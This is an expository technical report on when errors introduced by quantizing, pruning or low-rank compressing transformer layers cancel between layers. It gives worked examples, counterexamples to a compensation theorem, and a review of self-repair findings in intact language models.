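# Error cancellation between layers of compressed transformers: when it holds and how to test it

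## What it means for one layer to cancel another's error

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Its layers, often several dozen, process a text one after another to produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Engineers simplify transformers to make them cheaper to run, and researchers do so to make them easier to understand. Simplifying a transformer slightly changes the output of at least one layer, and this change counts as an error relative to the original model. Errors from different layers can add up or offset each other. If they offset each other, the simplified model may score almost as well as the original even though several of its parts are individually wrong. The offset may be a stable property of the network, or it may depend on the particular text used to fit or measure it.

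### The residual stream

For each token in a text, a transformer holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts as a representation of the token itself. Every layer adds to this vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that take their input from the stream and add their output to it. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into next-token probabilities.

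Since layers only add, whatever one layer contributes stays in the sum until a later layer contributes its negative. This holds for errors as much as for useful information. Write $h^{(\ell)}$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and $u^{(\ell)}$ for what that layer adds, so that $h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + u^{(\ell)}$. Now run the original and the simplified model on the same text and let $\Delta$ stand for the simplified value minus the original one. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the form that Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, use:

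$$\Delta h^{(\ell)} = \Delta h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta u^{(\ell)}$$

The term $\Delta h^{(\ell-1)}$ is the inherited error, the change in a layer's input caused by earlier simplifications. The term $\Delta u^{(\ell)}$ is the error in what the layer itself adds. This error arises because the layer's own weights may have changed and because its input has changed, so even an untouched layer would now add something different. Every earlier simplification therefore affects the input to a layer late in the stack. *OneComp* (2026), which presents a software package for compressing models, treats this "error propagation" as the central difficulty of compressing a network one layer at a time.

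How bad can it get? *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a worst-case bound in which each later layer multiplies an early error by $1 + K$, where $K$ limits how strongly that layer can magnify a change in its input. A bound of this kind adds up the sizes of errors and ignores their directions. The actual outcome depends on direction, as the squared length of the error shows:

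$$\|\Delta h^{(\ell)}\|^2 = \|\Delta h^{(\ell-1)}\|^2 + \|\Delta u^{(\ell)}\|^2 + 2\,\langle \Delta h^{(\ell-1)}, \Delta u^{(\ell)} \rangle$$

The last term is an inner product, which is negative when the two errors point in broadly opposite directions. For example, in a two-dimensional stream, if the inherited error is (3, 0) and a layer adds an error of (−2, 1), the combined error is (1, 1). Its length is about 1.4, while the separate errors have lengths of 3 and about 2.2. If errors of the same lengths were at right angles, the combined length would be about 3.7.

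Two errors cancel when they have opposite signs, which makes the combined error smaller than the sum of their sizes. The upstream module is the earlier, simplified part of the network, and the downstream module is the later part that receives its output. Compensation is a change in the downstream module's weights or output that offsets error from the upstream module, whether somebody fitted it on purpose or the model already had it.

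### Kinds of simplification

Quantization stores each weight (one of the learned numbers inside a layer) with fewer bits. Four bits distinguish only sixteen levels, so rounding changes nearly every weight slightly. Pruning removes weights that seem redundant, usually by setting them to zero. Low-rank approximation replaces a large matrix of weights with the product of two thinner ones. Its standard tool is singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^T$ and orders its directions by how strongly the matrix stretches an input along each. Odema, De Micheli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* that the method truncates this factorization to a chosen number of directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, keeping 1,024 directions halves the number of weights. A coarser method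 removes entire layers, so the stream continues without their additions.

Interpretability research simplifies models for another reason, which is to work out what computation a trained network carries out. It replaces part of the model with an approximation that a person can inspect. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few "features", directions to which a researcher can attach a meaning, plus a leftover that the features do not capture. A transcoder imitates an MLP from input to output with similarly few active features. If a researcher runs the model on the approximation alone, later layers receive input without the leftover. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) uses less elaborate simplifications. It compresses the vectors that determine attention into a few dimensions, or swaps each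 for the nearest of a small set of typical vectors, and then runs the result as a stand-in for the original model.

### Calibration data and average scores

Many compression methods work on a trained model without retraining it. To get examples of the vectors that typically reach each layer, they run a small sample of text, called the calibration data, through the model. The usual sample is 128 examples of 2,048 tokens each, or about 262,000 tokens (Williams and Aletras, 2023, *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*). It helps determine which weights a pruning method removes and which parameters a quantizer uses (*Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, 2025).

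In the common layer-by-layer scheme, the method looks for compressed weights $\widehat{W}$ that minimise

$$\|WX - \widehat{W}X\|^2$$

where $W$ holds the original weights and $X$ the layer's inputs on the calibration text. Nothing in this expression penalises a wrong output on inputs that $X$ does not represent. Sound use of calibration data therefore needs held-out text as well: text that nobody used to fit a correction or to choose between corrections.

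Developers then usually judge the result by two averages. One is accuracy on a set of questions. The other is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, define it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices at each step, so a perplexity of ten corresponds to choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The value depends heavily on the text, as the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) stresses, so a perplexity reported without a named test set means little.

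Perplexity and accuracy can stay the same even when a model's individual predictions change. Suppose the original model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and the compressed model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The perplexity is 2.5 in both cases. Accuracy also stays the same if fifty answers go from right to wrong and fifty go from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call such changes "flips". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, describes a difference in accuracy as what remains after opposite changes cancel, and argues that it is least informative when two models are very similar, which is when developers want to claim that the models are equivalent.

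This averaging effect is different from cancellation between layers. Flips offset each other across test questions, but each one is a real change in behaviour. When layers cancel, their errors offset inside the network on a single input, so the output for that input stays close to the original. An unchanged average is compatible with either, and it does not show on which inputs the layers cancelled.

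### Where cancellation comes from

A compressed layer can be deliberately fitted to correct error from earlier layers. The layer-wise objective above assumes that the layer receives the original input $X$, but once earlier layers have changed, it receives a different input $\widehat{X}$. *Quantization Error Propagation* (Arai and Ichikawa, 2025) adjusts the downstream weights to compensate for the difference. Odema and colleagues apply the same idea to low-rank approximation by minimising the distance between $WX$ and $\widehat{W}\widehat{X}$, so that the compressed layer on its perturbed input imitates the original layer on its clean one. However, part of the inherited error bypasses the layer through the residual stream, and *LoaQ* (2025) criticises methods of this type for leaving that part uncorrected. Even where a layer can correct the error, doing so lowers the final error only under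 certain algebraic conditions.

Opposition between layers can also arise in training, before any compression. Chen and colleagues find that in pretrained models the error a layer adds tends to oppose the error it inherits. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring layers of several intact models partly reverse each other's contributions. Because this opposition was learned from far more text than a calibration set contains, there is some reason to expect it to hold more widely than a correction fitted to such a set, though it is not guaranteed for any particular input.

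Finally, errors can offset each other by luck, as when two rounding errors happen to have opposite signs. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) points out that if a method then removes the inherited error, nothing offsets the new rounding error, and the output can get worse. Two unrelated error vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so luck alone should seldom cancel much of a whole vector. Lucky offsets are much more common in a test score, because it is a single number that each error can only raise or lower. Anyone who tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best on a given text will tend to select for these offsets.

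### New inputs and edits

A distribution shift is a change in the inputs between fitting and use. The new text may come from another language or subject, or it may contain only familiar features in new combinations. A targeted edit changes one weight, one direction in the model's internal vectors or one stored fact to alter one behaviour.

Suppose a shop scale reads five percent heavy, and the clerk, who mostly weighs one-kilogram bags, has learned to subtract 50 grams. The bills for those bags are right. But a three-kilogram bag reads 3,150 grams, so after the deduction the customer pays for 100 grams too many. If a technician correctly repairs the scale and the clerk keeps subtracting 50 grams, customers will pay for only 950 grams when they buy a one-kilogram bag.

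In a transformer the shift can be subtler. Suppose simplifying an upstream module adds an error of $0.5b$ along some direction of the residual stream, where $b$ is the strength of a feature such as "this is a legal text". Calibration then fits a downstream module that subtracts $0.5c$ along the same direction, where $c$ is the strength of "this text has numbered clauses". The remaining error, $0.5(b - c)$, is near zero as long as the two features have about the same strength, as they might in a calibration sample full of contracts. In a numbered recipe, $c$ is high but $b$ is near zero, so the correction itself introduces an error of about $-0.5c$. Repairing the upstream module has the same effect on the contracts, because it removes $0.5b$ and leaves $-0.5c$ behind.

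Cancellation is not in itself a defect, since a layer may subtract another layer's output as part of a sound computation. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads free up space in the residual stream by adding the negative of what earlier layers put there, perhaps only under certain conditions. Suppose a downstream module subtracts half of whatever the stream contains along a given direction. If an upstream simplification adds an error $e$ along that direction, the module removes $0.5e$, whether the text is a contract or a recipe. If an edit removes the error, the module stops making the extra subtraction, because it responds to the error itself, whereas the module fitted on contracts responded to something that usually accompanied the error.

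The two modules may have indistinguishable scores on the contracts. The central question about a simplified model that performs well is therefore whether it still computes the same thing as the original or has two errors that offset each other on familiar inputs. This report calls the second case "fragile cancellation", which is a descriptive label and not an established term. The offset holds on average over one distribution of inputs but fails on others or after an edit.

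## Theory: when a later layer's correction is safe and when it fails

### A worked example with two features

In the contract example, numbered clauses could substitute for legal text only because the two occurred together in the calibration sample. A smaller, constructed example shows exactly how much error such a substitution causes on other data.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. On the calibration data their correlation is $r = 0.9$. The original network computes $x_1 + x_2$. An engineer then simplifies the upstream module so that it passes on $x_1$ and drops $x_2$. The downstream module used to add the two features and now receives only one. If it outputs $k x_1$, the mean squared error on the calibration data is

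$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 + x_2 - k x_1)^2\big] = (1-k)^2 + 2(1-k)r + 1$$

which is smallest at $k = 1 + r = 1.9$. The extra $0.9x_1$ is the best linear prediction of the missing feature from the one that is left. What remains is the error $x_2 - 0.9x_1$. On new data with the same variances but a correlation of $s$, its mean square is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rs$$

Without compensation, the error is $x_2$, and its mean square is 1 for any correlation. The table also shows the result of applying half the correction, $k = 1.45$.

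| Correlation on the new data | Variance of the target | Error, no compensation | Error, half compensation | Error, full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (as in calibration) | 3.8 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 0.45 | 2.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.81 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.01 | 3.43 |

On the calibration distribution, the simplified network reproduces 95 percent of the target's variance, but full compensation does harm once $s$ falls below $r/2 = 0.45$. The correction can therefore start to increase the error while the features are still clearly positively correlated. At $s = -0.9$, the two features nearly cancel in the target and the error is 17 times the target's own variance, so a module that always output zero would do better. Half compensation is less accurate on the calibration data but does harm only when $s$ falls below $r/4$, or about 0.23.

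Edits can break the correction even when the text stays the same. Adding an amount $D$ to $x_1$ before the simplified module would move the original output by $D$, but it moves the simplified network's output by $1.9D$. Adding $D$ to $x_2$ should also move the output by $D$, but the simplified network's output doesn't change. Adding $D$ to both moves the output by $1.9D$ instead of $2D$, which is nearly right. The simplified network responds exactly as the original does only when an edit moves $x_2$ by 0.9 times as much as $x_1$, following the correlation in the calibration data. Targeted edits seldom do this, because they are meant to change one variable without changing the variables that usually vary with it. Restoring $x_2$ upstream is also an edit, and it produces an output of $1.9x_1 + x_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.81.

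### The correction in a real layer

Compression methods fit the same kind of correction for whole matrices of weights. In the version that Arai and Ichikawa proposed and Guo analyses, the method changes a layer's weights $W$ before it rounds them:

$$W^* = W + \alpha\, W \delta \widehat{X}^\top \big(\widehat{X}\widehat{X}^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad \delta = X - \widehat{X}$$

As before, $X$ holds the layer's original inputs on the calibration text and $\widehat{X}$ holds its inputs after earlier layers are simplified, with one column per token. The difference $\delta = X - \widehat{X}$ is the inherited error with its sign reversed. The Gram matrix $\widehat{X}\widehat{X}^\top$ measures how strongly each pair of input coordinates varies together over the calibration text. The strength $\alpha$ ranges from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which applies the full correction.

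The formula is easier to read in two steps. Write $M = \delta \widehat{X}^\top (\widehat{X}\widehat{X}^\top)^{-1}$. These are the least-squares regression coefficients for predicting $\delta$ from $\widehat{X}$, so $M\widehat{X}$ is the best linear prediction, on the calibration text, of what the input lacks. The corrected layer computes $W(\widehat{X} + \alpha M\widehat{X})$. It adds the prediction to its input and then applies its ordinary weights. In the two-feature example $W$ is $(1, 1)$, $M$ predicts $0.9x_1$ for the missing second feature, and at full strength $W^*$ is $(1.9, 1)$. (The second input is always zero in that example, so the Gram matrix has no ordinary inverse. A pseudo-inverse, which ignores empty directions, gives this answer.)

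Now let a new input arrive as the vector $\hat{x}$, with a missing part $\delta$. The original layer would output $W(\hat{x} + \delta)$ and the corrected layer outputs $W(\hat{x} + \alpha M\hat{x})$, so the remaining error is $W(\delta - \alpha M\hat{x})$. Suppose that on the new text the best linear prediction has coefficients $M'$ instead of $M$, and let $e$ be the part of $\delta$ that no linear prediction recovers. The mean squared error then splits into two terms:

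$$\mathbb{E}\,\|We\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|W(M' - \alpha M)\hat{x}\|^2$$

No linear correction can remove the first term. When the correction is applied at full strength, the second term is zero if $M' = M$ and grows with the square of the difference between them. The new text can therefore differ from the calibration text in vocabulary, style and subject without harming the correction, as long as the fitted linear relation between the inherited error and the layer's input still holds.

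In some cases this relation holds for every possible input. Suppose the earlier part of the network multiplies its input $z$ by an invertible square matrix $V$, and rounding changes that matrix to $V + F$, which is also invertible. The downstream layer then receives $\hat{x} = (V+F)z$ instead of $Vz$, so the missing term is $-Fz = -F(V+F)^{-1}\hat{x}$ for every $z$. Any calibration sample varied enough to cover all input directions therefore yields the same $M$, whether it consists of contracts or recipes. The correction works on new text, but it fails if the upstream matrix is later restored to $V$, because the downstream layer still adds the predicted missing term to an input that is now complete.

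The relation depends on the data once the simplification destroys information. If pruning or low-rank approximation removes $x_2$, the correction can only infer it from features that usually accompany it. Nonlinearity can have a similar effect even when no information is lost. For example, a unit might output $z$ for positive $z$, while its simplified version outputs $z - 0.2$ when $z$ is above 0.2. If $z$ is always close to 1 in the calibration text, the simplified unit outputs about 0.8, so the fitted correction multiplies its input by 1.25. For a new input with $z = 5$, the simplified unit outputs 4.8 and the correction raises this to 6, which increases the error from 0.2 to 1.

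Compensation inside a single layer follows the same arithmetic. GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, rounds the weights in each row one at a time and shifts the weights not yet rounded to offset each rounding error. *Revisiting Error Feedback for Model Quantization* (Keung, Cui and colleagues, 2026) derives the best shift from the inverse of the same kind of Gram matrix. For two inputs with correlation $r$, if rounding changes the first weight by $p$, the best shift for the second is $-rp$. On data with correlation $s$, this leaves a mean squared error of $p^2(1 + r^2 - 2rs)$, the same as the two-feature formula.

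A correction that uses the actual error does not need any such relation. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks that add many small updates to a state stored at low precision. If a hundred steps each add 0.01 to a state that can only hold multiples of 0.1, every update is rounded away and the state stays at 0 instead of reaching 1. The remedy is to keep what rounding removed and add it to the next update. Each leftover is then subtracted at one step and added back at the next, so the final total is off by at most one leftover. This works for any sequence of updates, but the leftover must be stored at higher precision.

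### Removing one error can expose another

The analysis so far covers only the inherited error. In practice the method also rounds the corrected weights, which adds a new error in the downstream layer. Guo asks when the correction still guarantees an output error no larger than without it, and begins with a case small enough to check by hand.

Two layers each multiply by 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Rounding changes the first weight to $1 + \varepsilon$ and the second to $1 - \varepsilon$. Without compensation, the output is $(1+\varepsilon)(1-\varepsilon) = 1 - \varepsilon^2$, so the two errors nearly cancel. With full compensation, the second layer's target weight becomes $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which would undo the first layer's error exactly. Rounding again lowers the second weight by $\varepsilon$, and the output is $1 - \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$,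 compensation increases the output error from 0.01 to 0.11. If rounding had raised both weights by 0.1, the uncorrected error would have been 0.21 and compensation would have reduced it to 0.11.

An exact identity for one layer shows what separates the two outcomes. Let $A = W\delta$ be what the layer's output lacks because of its input. Let $E$ be the rounding error in the layer's own weights and $B = E\widehat{X}$ its effect on the output. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps only the part of $A$ that a linear function of $\widehat{X}$ can reproduce, so that $AP$ is the part the correction can reach. The output then misses the original by $R_\alpha = A(I - \alpha P) - B$, and

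$$\|R_\alpha\|^2 - \|R_0\|^2 = -\alpha(2-\alpha)\,d + 2\alpha c, \qquad d = \|AP\|^2, \quad c = \langle AP, B\rangle$$

The $d$ term is the benefit of removing inherited error. The cross term $c$ is positive when the inherited error and the new rounding error were offsetting each other, and it measures the cancellation lost when one of them is removed. The correction does harm exactly when $2c > (2-\alpha)d$, which means $c > d/2$ at full strength and $c > 3d/4$ at half strength. With the rounding error held fixed, the best strength is $1 - c/d$, clipped to $[0, 1]$. In the two-weight example, $c$ is slightly larger than $d$, so the best strength is 0.

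The example refutes a theorem by Arai and Ichikawa, which states that their correction never increases an upper bound on the output error, for any choice of strengths and any fixed rounding errors shared by both schemes. Guo computes that the correction raises the bound in the example from $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$ to $2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$. A companion proposition states that the output error falls steadily as the strength approaches 1. It also fails under the assumption of shared rounding errors, since the error in the example is $\alpha\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$, which grows with the strength $\alpha$. In proving the theorem, Arai and Ichikawa correctly showed that the correction shrinks $A$, but then misapplied the triangle inequality to conclude that it shrinks $A - B$. This doesn't follow, because making one term of a difference smaller can make the difference larger.

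A second gap in the proof matters for deeper networks. The proof compares the two schemes on the same layer input, but from the second layer on, corrected and uncorrected networks usually receive different inputs. Guo gives a chain of three weights, all equal to 1, with rounding errors of $1/2$, $-1/10$ and $-7/27$. The correction never makes any layer worse on the corrected network's own inputs. But the uncorrected network outputs the correct value of 1 because the three errors cancel, while the corrected output is off by 0.22. Improvement is therefore not guaranteed, although this does not contradict the improvements that Arai and Ichikawa measured.

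### What linear networks guarantee

Correction does harm only when the new rounding error is related to the inherited error. To rule out these cases, the new error has to average to zero for every given value of the inherited error, not just overall. For example, suppose a coin toss sets both errors to +1 or both to −1. Each error averages to zero, yet the uncorrected layer is always exactly right and the fully corrected layer is always off by 1.

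Random rounding can achieve this. In subtractive dither, the quantizer adds a random number to each weight before rounding and subtracts the same number afterwards. On an unlimited grid with spacing $\Delta$, the resulting error is uniform between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, whatever the weight was. The cross term then averages to zero and only the benefit remains. For two scalar layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, an input $x$ and rounding errors of variance $\sigma^2$, Guo derives a mean squared output error of

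$$x^2\sigma^2\big[(1-\alpha)^2W_2^2 + W_1^2 + \sigma^2\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength in the second layer. Full compensation removes the contribution of the first layer's rounding, $x^2\sigma^2W_2^2$, and leaves the rest. With both weights equal to 1 and fine rounding, it halves the error.

Guo extends the result to linear networks of any depth, in which no nonlinear function stands between the matrices. The mean squared output error with compensation is then no larger than without it, under four conditions:

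- The strengths lie between 0 and 1, and somebody fixes them in advance.
- Given everything that happened in earlier layers, each layer's rounding error averages to zero.
- A fixed rule, the same for the corrected and the uncorrected network, determines how large the rounding errors are on average for a given layer input.
- The Gram matrices have inverses wherever the method applies a correction.

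The proof must track the size of the layer inputs as well as their error, because a larger input amplifies the next rounding error. Compensation limits both. For random square weight matrices and very fine rounding, the uncompensated error in a network of $L$ layers is about $L$ times the fully compensated one, since only the last layer's rounding error remains after compensation. The theorem compares compensation with no compensation and does not show that more compensation is better. In one three-layer example, the mean squared error is 1.5 without compensation, 0.65 with half-strength compensation in the second layer, and 0.75 at full strength.

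Real quantizers often violate these conditions. They usually round to the nearest value without dither, and their grids are limited. When a target lies outside the grid, the quantizer moves it to the nearest end, which adds an error with a consistent sign. In a two-by-two example on the grid {0, 1, 2, 3}, a weight of 4 becomes 3, and the error in a neighbouring weight partly offsets this error. Correcting the neighbour removes that offset and raises the mean squared error from 0.625 to 1.375. Keung and colleagues found a related problem with error feedback inside a layer. They derived a design that is optimal if rounding errors are independent and have a fixed variance, but in their experiments it did not always perform better with a real quantizer that has few levels.

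### Two ways a ReLU breaks the guarantee

A ReLU is a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem no longer holds if there is a ReLU between the layers, even with ideal dither.

The guarantee can fail because rounding noise can turn on a unit that should be off. In Guo's example, the original network feeds $-1/4$ into its last ReLU, so the correct output is 0, and an error occurs only when rounding noise pushes the input above zero. Compensation brings the input's average back to $-1/4$, reduces its overall variance, and makes positive outputs slightly rarer. But the positive outputs that still occur are larger, and the mean squared output error rises from 0.0056 to 0.0082.

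The guarantee can also fail when no unit changes its state. If a unit is inactive on a calibration sample, its output is zero, so any error it has before the ReLU doesn't affect the output. The correction fits one weight matrix to all samples and lowers the total error before the ReLU, which includes these errors with equal weight. It may therefore increase the error on a sample where the unit is active while reducing it on one where the unit is inactive. Guo constructs a case with three samples in which only one output is active. There the inherited part of the mean squared error rises from $18/27$ to $20/27$ of $t^2$, where $t$ is the largest possible rounding error. In simulations the excess stayed close to the predicted $2/27$ of $t^2$ for $t$ from 0.0005 to 0.1.

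Guo extends the guarantee to ReLU networks under two further conditions. Rounding must never change which units are active, and the fit must not mix samples that have different patterns of active units. If it mixes them only slightly, Guo gives an explicit bound on the possible harm. Avoiding all mixing is a strict requirement because the groups of samples would have to occupy separate directions in the layer's input space, so there could be no more groups than the space has dimensions. Nobody has shown that a trained network meets these conditions, and the analysis does not cover the smoother functions that most current language models use in place of ReLU.

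### A coarse grid with no randomness

Guo shows that full-strength correction can make the whole network's output worse even when the quantizer rounds optimally. Optimal rounding here means that the corrected layer's output, on the input it actually receives, is at least as close to the original as any other choice of rounded weights would make it. The problem therefore doesn't depend on the simplification in the two-weight counterexample, which gives both schemes the same rounding error although they round different targets, whereas a real quantizer chooses the nearest available value to each target.

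Suppose three layers have one weight each, $7/5$, $2$ and $18/25$, and each rounded weight can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. For an input of 1, the original output is $1.4 \times 2 \times 0.72 = 2.016$. Simple rounding gives the weights 1, 2 and 1 and an output of 2, so the error is 0.016. Rounding 1.4 down to 1 loses more than a quarter of the signal, but the error is small because rounding 0.72 up to 1 happens to restore nearly all of it.

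With compensation, the first weight still rounds to 1. The second weight is then adjusted to make up for the loss, so its target is $1.4 \times 2 = 2.8$, which rounds to 3. This brings the signal after the second layer closer to its original value of 2.8, since it is now 3 instead of 2. The third weight would have to be $2.016/3 = 0.672$ to recover the original output, but it again rounds to 1. The output is 3 and the error is 0.984, about sixty times the uncorrected one. The error grows because the second layer's correction removes the error that the third layer's rounding was offsetting.

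| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 2 | 0.72 | 2.016 | |
| Rounded without compensation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.016 |
| Rounded with full compensation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.984 |

The result holds throughout a range of weights in which the original output is below 2.5. Above 2.5, compensation gives the smaller error. For example, if the third weight is 1.1 instead of 0.72, the original output is 3.08, and the error is 0.08 with compensation and 1.08 without. With the original three weights, lowering the strength in the second layer below $5/8$ also avoids the harm, because the second target then rounds to 2. The grid is very coarse, at two bits per weight, and a finer one would let the third layer correct most of the error the second leaves.

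All of Guo's theorems and counterexamples hold the calibration input fixed, and only the rounding varies in the probabilistic results. The guarantee for linear networks therefore applies to the text on which the method fitted its correction and does not by itself extend to other text. The failures also occur on the calibration data, so they don't require a distribution shift. In two small language models, Guo measured $c/d$ within 0.07 of zero for ordinary rounding, far from the harmful range, and found more trouble on held-out text. Choices made on calibration data can carry over to other data, at least in simple settings. Keung and colleagues built 100 small synthetic networks and used calibration data to choose how much weight the quantizer should give to effects on later layers in each network. With four rounding levels, this choice lowered the error on test data in 75 networks, left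 it unchanged in 21 and raised it in 4.

### How often separate paths cancel

The errors in the two-weight example canceled because they were chosen to cancel. We also need to know how often to expect cancellation in a network that nobody designed to produce it. Statisticians who infer causes from correlations have studied a closely related question.

Suppose a variable $X_1$ has variance 1 and affects $X_3$ directly with strength $a_{13}$. It also affects $X_2$ with strength $a_{12}$, and $X_2$ affects $X_3$ with strength $a_{23}$. The covariance of $X_1$ and $X_3$ is then $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23}$, which is zero when $a_{12} = 0.8$, $a_{23} = 0.5$ and $a_{13} = -0.4$. With these values, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are uncorrelated even though two causal paths link them, and changing the strength of either path alone would make them correlated. Many causal discovery methods assume that such cancellation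 does not happen, as part of an assumption called faithfulness. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) names cancellation along several causal paths as a way to violate it.

With a finite amount of data, nobody can tell a very small correlation from none, so near-cancellation does the same damage as exact cancellation. The usual defence covers only the exact case. If the strengths come from a continuous distribution, the probability that $a_{13}$ equals $-a_{12}a_{23}$ exactly is zero. In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) showed how common near-cancellation is. They drew thousands of random networks of ten variables, with two neighbours per variable on average and strengths uniform between −1 and 1, and checked whether any correlation that should have been nonzero fell below a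 threshold. At least one did in nearly all the networks at a threshold of 0.1, in about 90 percent at 0.01 and in about 70 percent at 0.001.

These figures overstate how common cancellation is. A network counts if any pair of variables has a tiny correlation when any set of the other variables is held fixed, and a correlation can also be tiny because a single strength is close to zero. In a tree, where only one path joins any two variables, that is the only reason, and the problem largely disappears when Uhler and colleagues exclude small strengths. In networks with many loops, the problem hardly diminishes, because large effects can cancel as well as small ones. For ten variables and a threshold of 0.001, their lower bound on the share of networks that count works out at about 1 percent for a tree and 64 percent for a network in which two of the variables connect to all the others.

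A transformer has many such routes. A change in an early layer reaches the output directly along the residual stream and also through every later layer that responds to it, so some individual effects could plausibly nearly cancel. This is only an analogy, because the causal result concerns single numbers with random strengths, and chance rarely cancels much of a whole error vector.

Random strengths would cancel exactly with probability zero, but least-squares fitting makes them cancel every time, since any correlation left between the error and the input would allow a better fit. In the two-feature example, treat $x_1$ as a cause of $x_2$ with strength 0.9. The remaining error, $x_2 - 0.9x_1$, depends on $x_1$ along two paths: through $x_2$ with strength $0.9 \times 1$, and directly with strength $-0.9$. These sum to zero. On data with a correlation of $s$, the covariance between $x_1$ and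 the error is $s - 0.9$, so the paths no longer cancel unless $s = 0.9$. A check on the calibration text will therefore find no correlation between $x_1$ and the error, even though an edit that raises $x_1$ alone by $D$ produces an error of magnitude $0.9D$.

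## Intact language models: layers that already oppose each other

Least-squares fitting makes errors cancel by design. Ordinary training can also make layers depend on each other, and in many language models it makes some layers oppose each other. Researchers have measured this in uncompressed models.

### Co-adapted layers in image networks

In *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 500 categories. They froze its first few layers, reset the remaining layers to random weights, and retrained only those on the same photographs. The new upper layers had the same input and training data as the old ones, so one might expect them to do equally well.

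Yosinski and colleagues froze a network's layers up to a cut and trained new layers above it. The retrained network matched the original's accuracy when the cut came after the first or second layer, but was less accurate when it came in the middle, especially after the fourth or fifth layer. A cut near the end did little damage because little remained to relearn. The loss also disappeared when the lower layers were trained along with the new ones. They concluded that successive middle layers contained "fragile co-adapted features", which work together in a way that training the upper layers alone could not recover.

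The experiment shows dependence between layers, but not necessarily cancellation. The original upper layers may have combined, amplified or opposed what the lower ones produced, and an accuracy score can't distinguish these cases. The network also had no residual stream. Still, refitting a downstream module to a fixed upstream one fell short here even with all the original training data, far more than a calibration sample contains.

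### Self-repair after an ablation

The first signs of opposition in language models came from ablation experiments. Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on unrelated text, and then measure how the model's predictions change. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) copy the name Mary to the output. When they ablated these "name movers", other heads copied the name instead.

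*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar response in a model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers ablated whole attention layers on factual prompts, later attention layers partly compensated. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the leading token, lowered it less after the ablation. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so learning to cope with missing units cannot fully explain it.

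Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this behaviour on general text and removed only one head at a time. Their measure starts from the logit, the score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit of the correct next token is approximately a sum too, with one term for each component. A component's term is its direct effect (DE). If nothing else responded to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the ablated head's direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

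$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

For example, if an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. In Pythia-1B, for example, they ablated each head in turn over a million tokens of the model's training text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens the rest of the network overcorrected, and the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head than with it.

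Part of this repair needs no response from any later layer. Before computing logits, a model divides the final stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that strongly favours the correct token tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of a model where nothing else comes after it, the logit changes by

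$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

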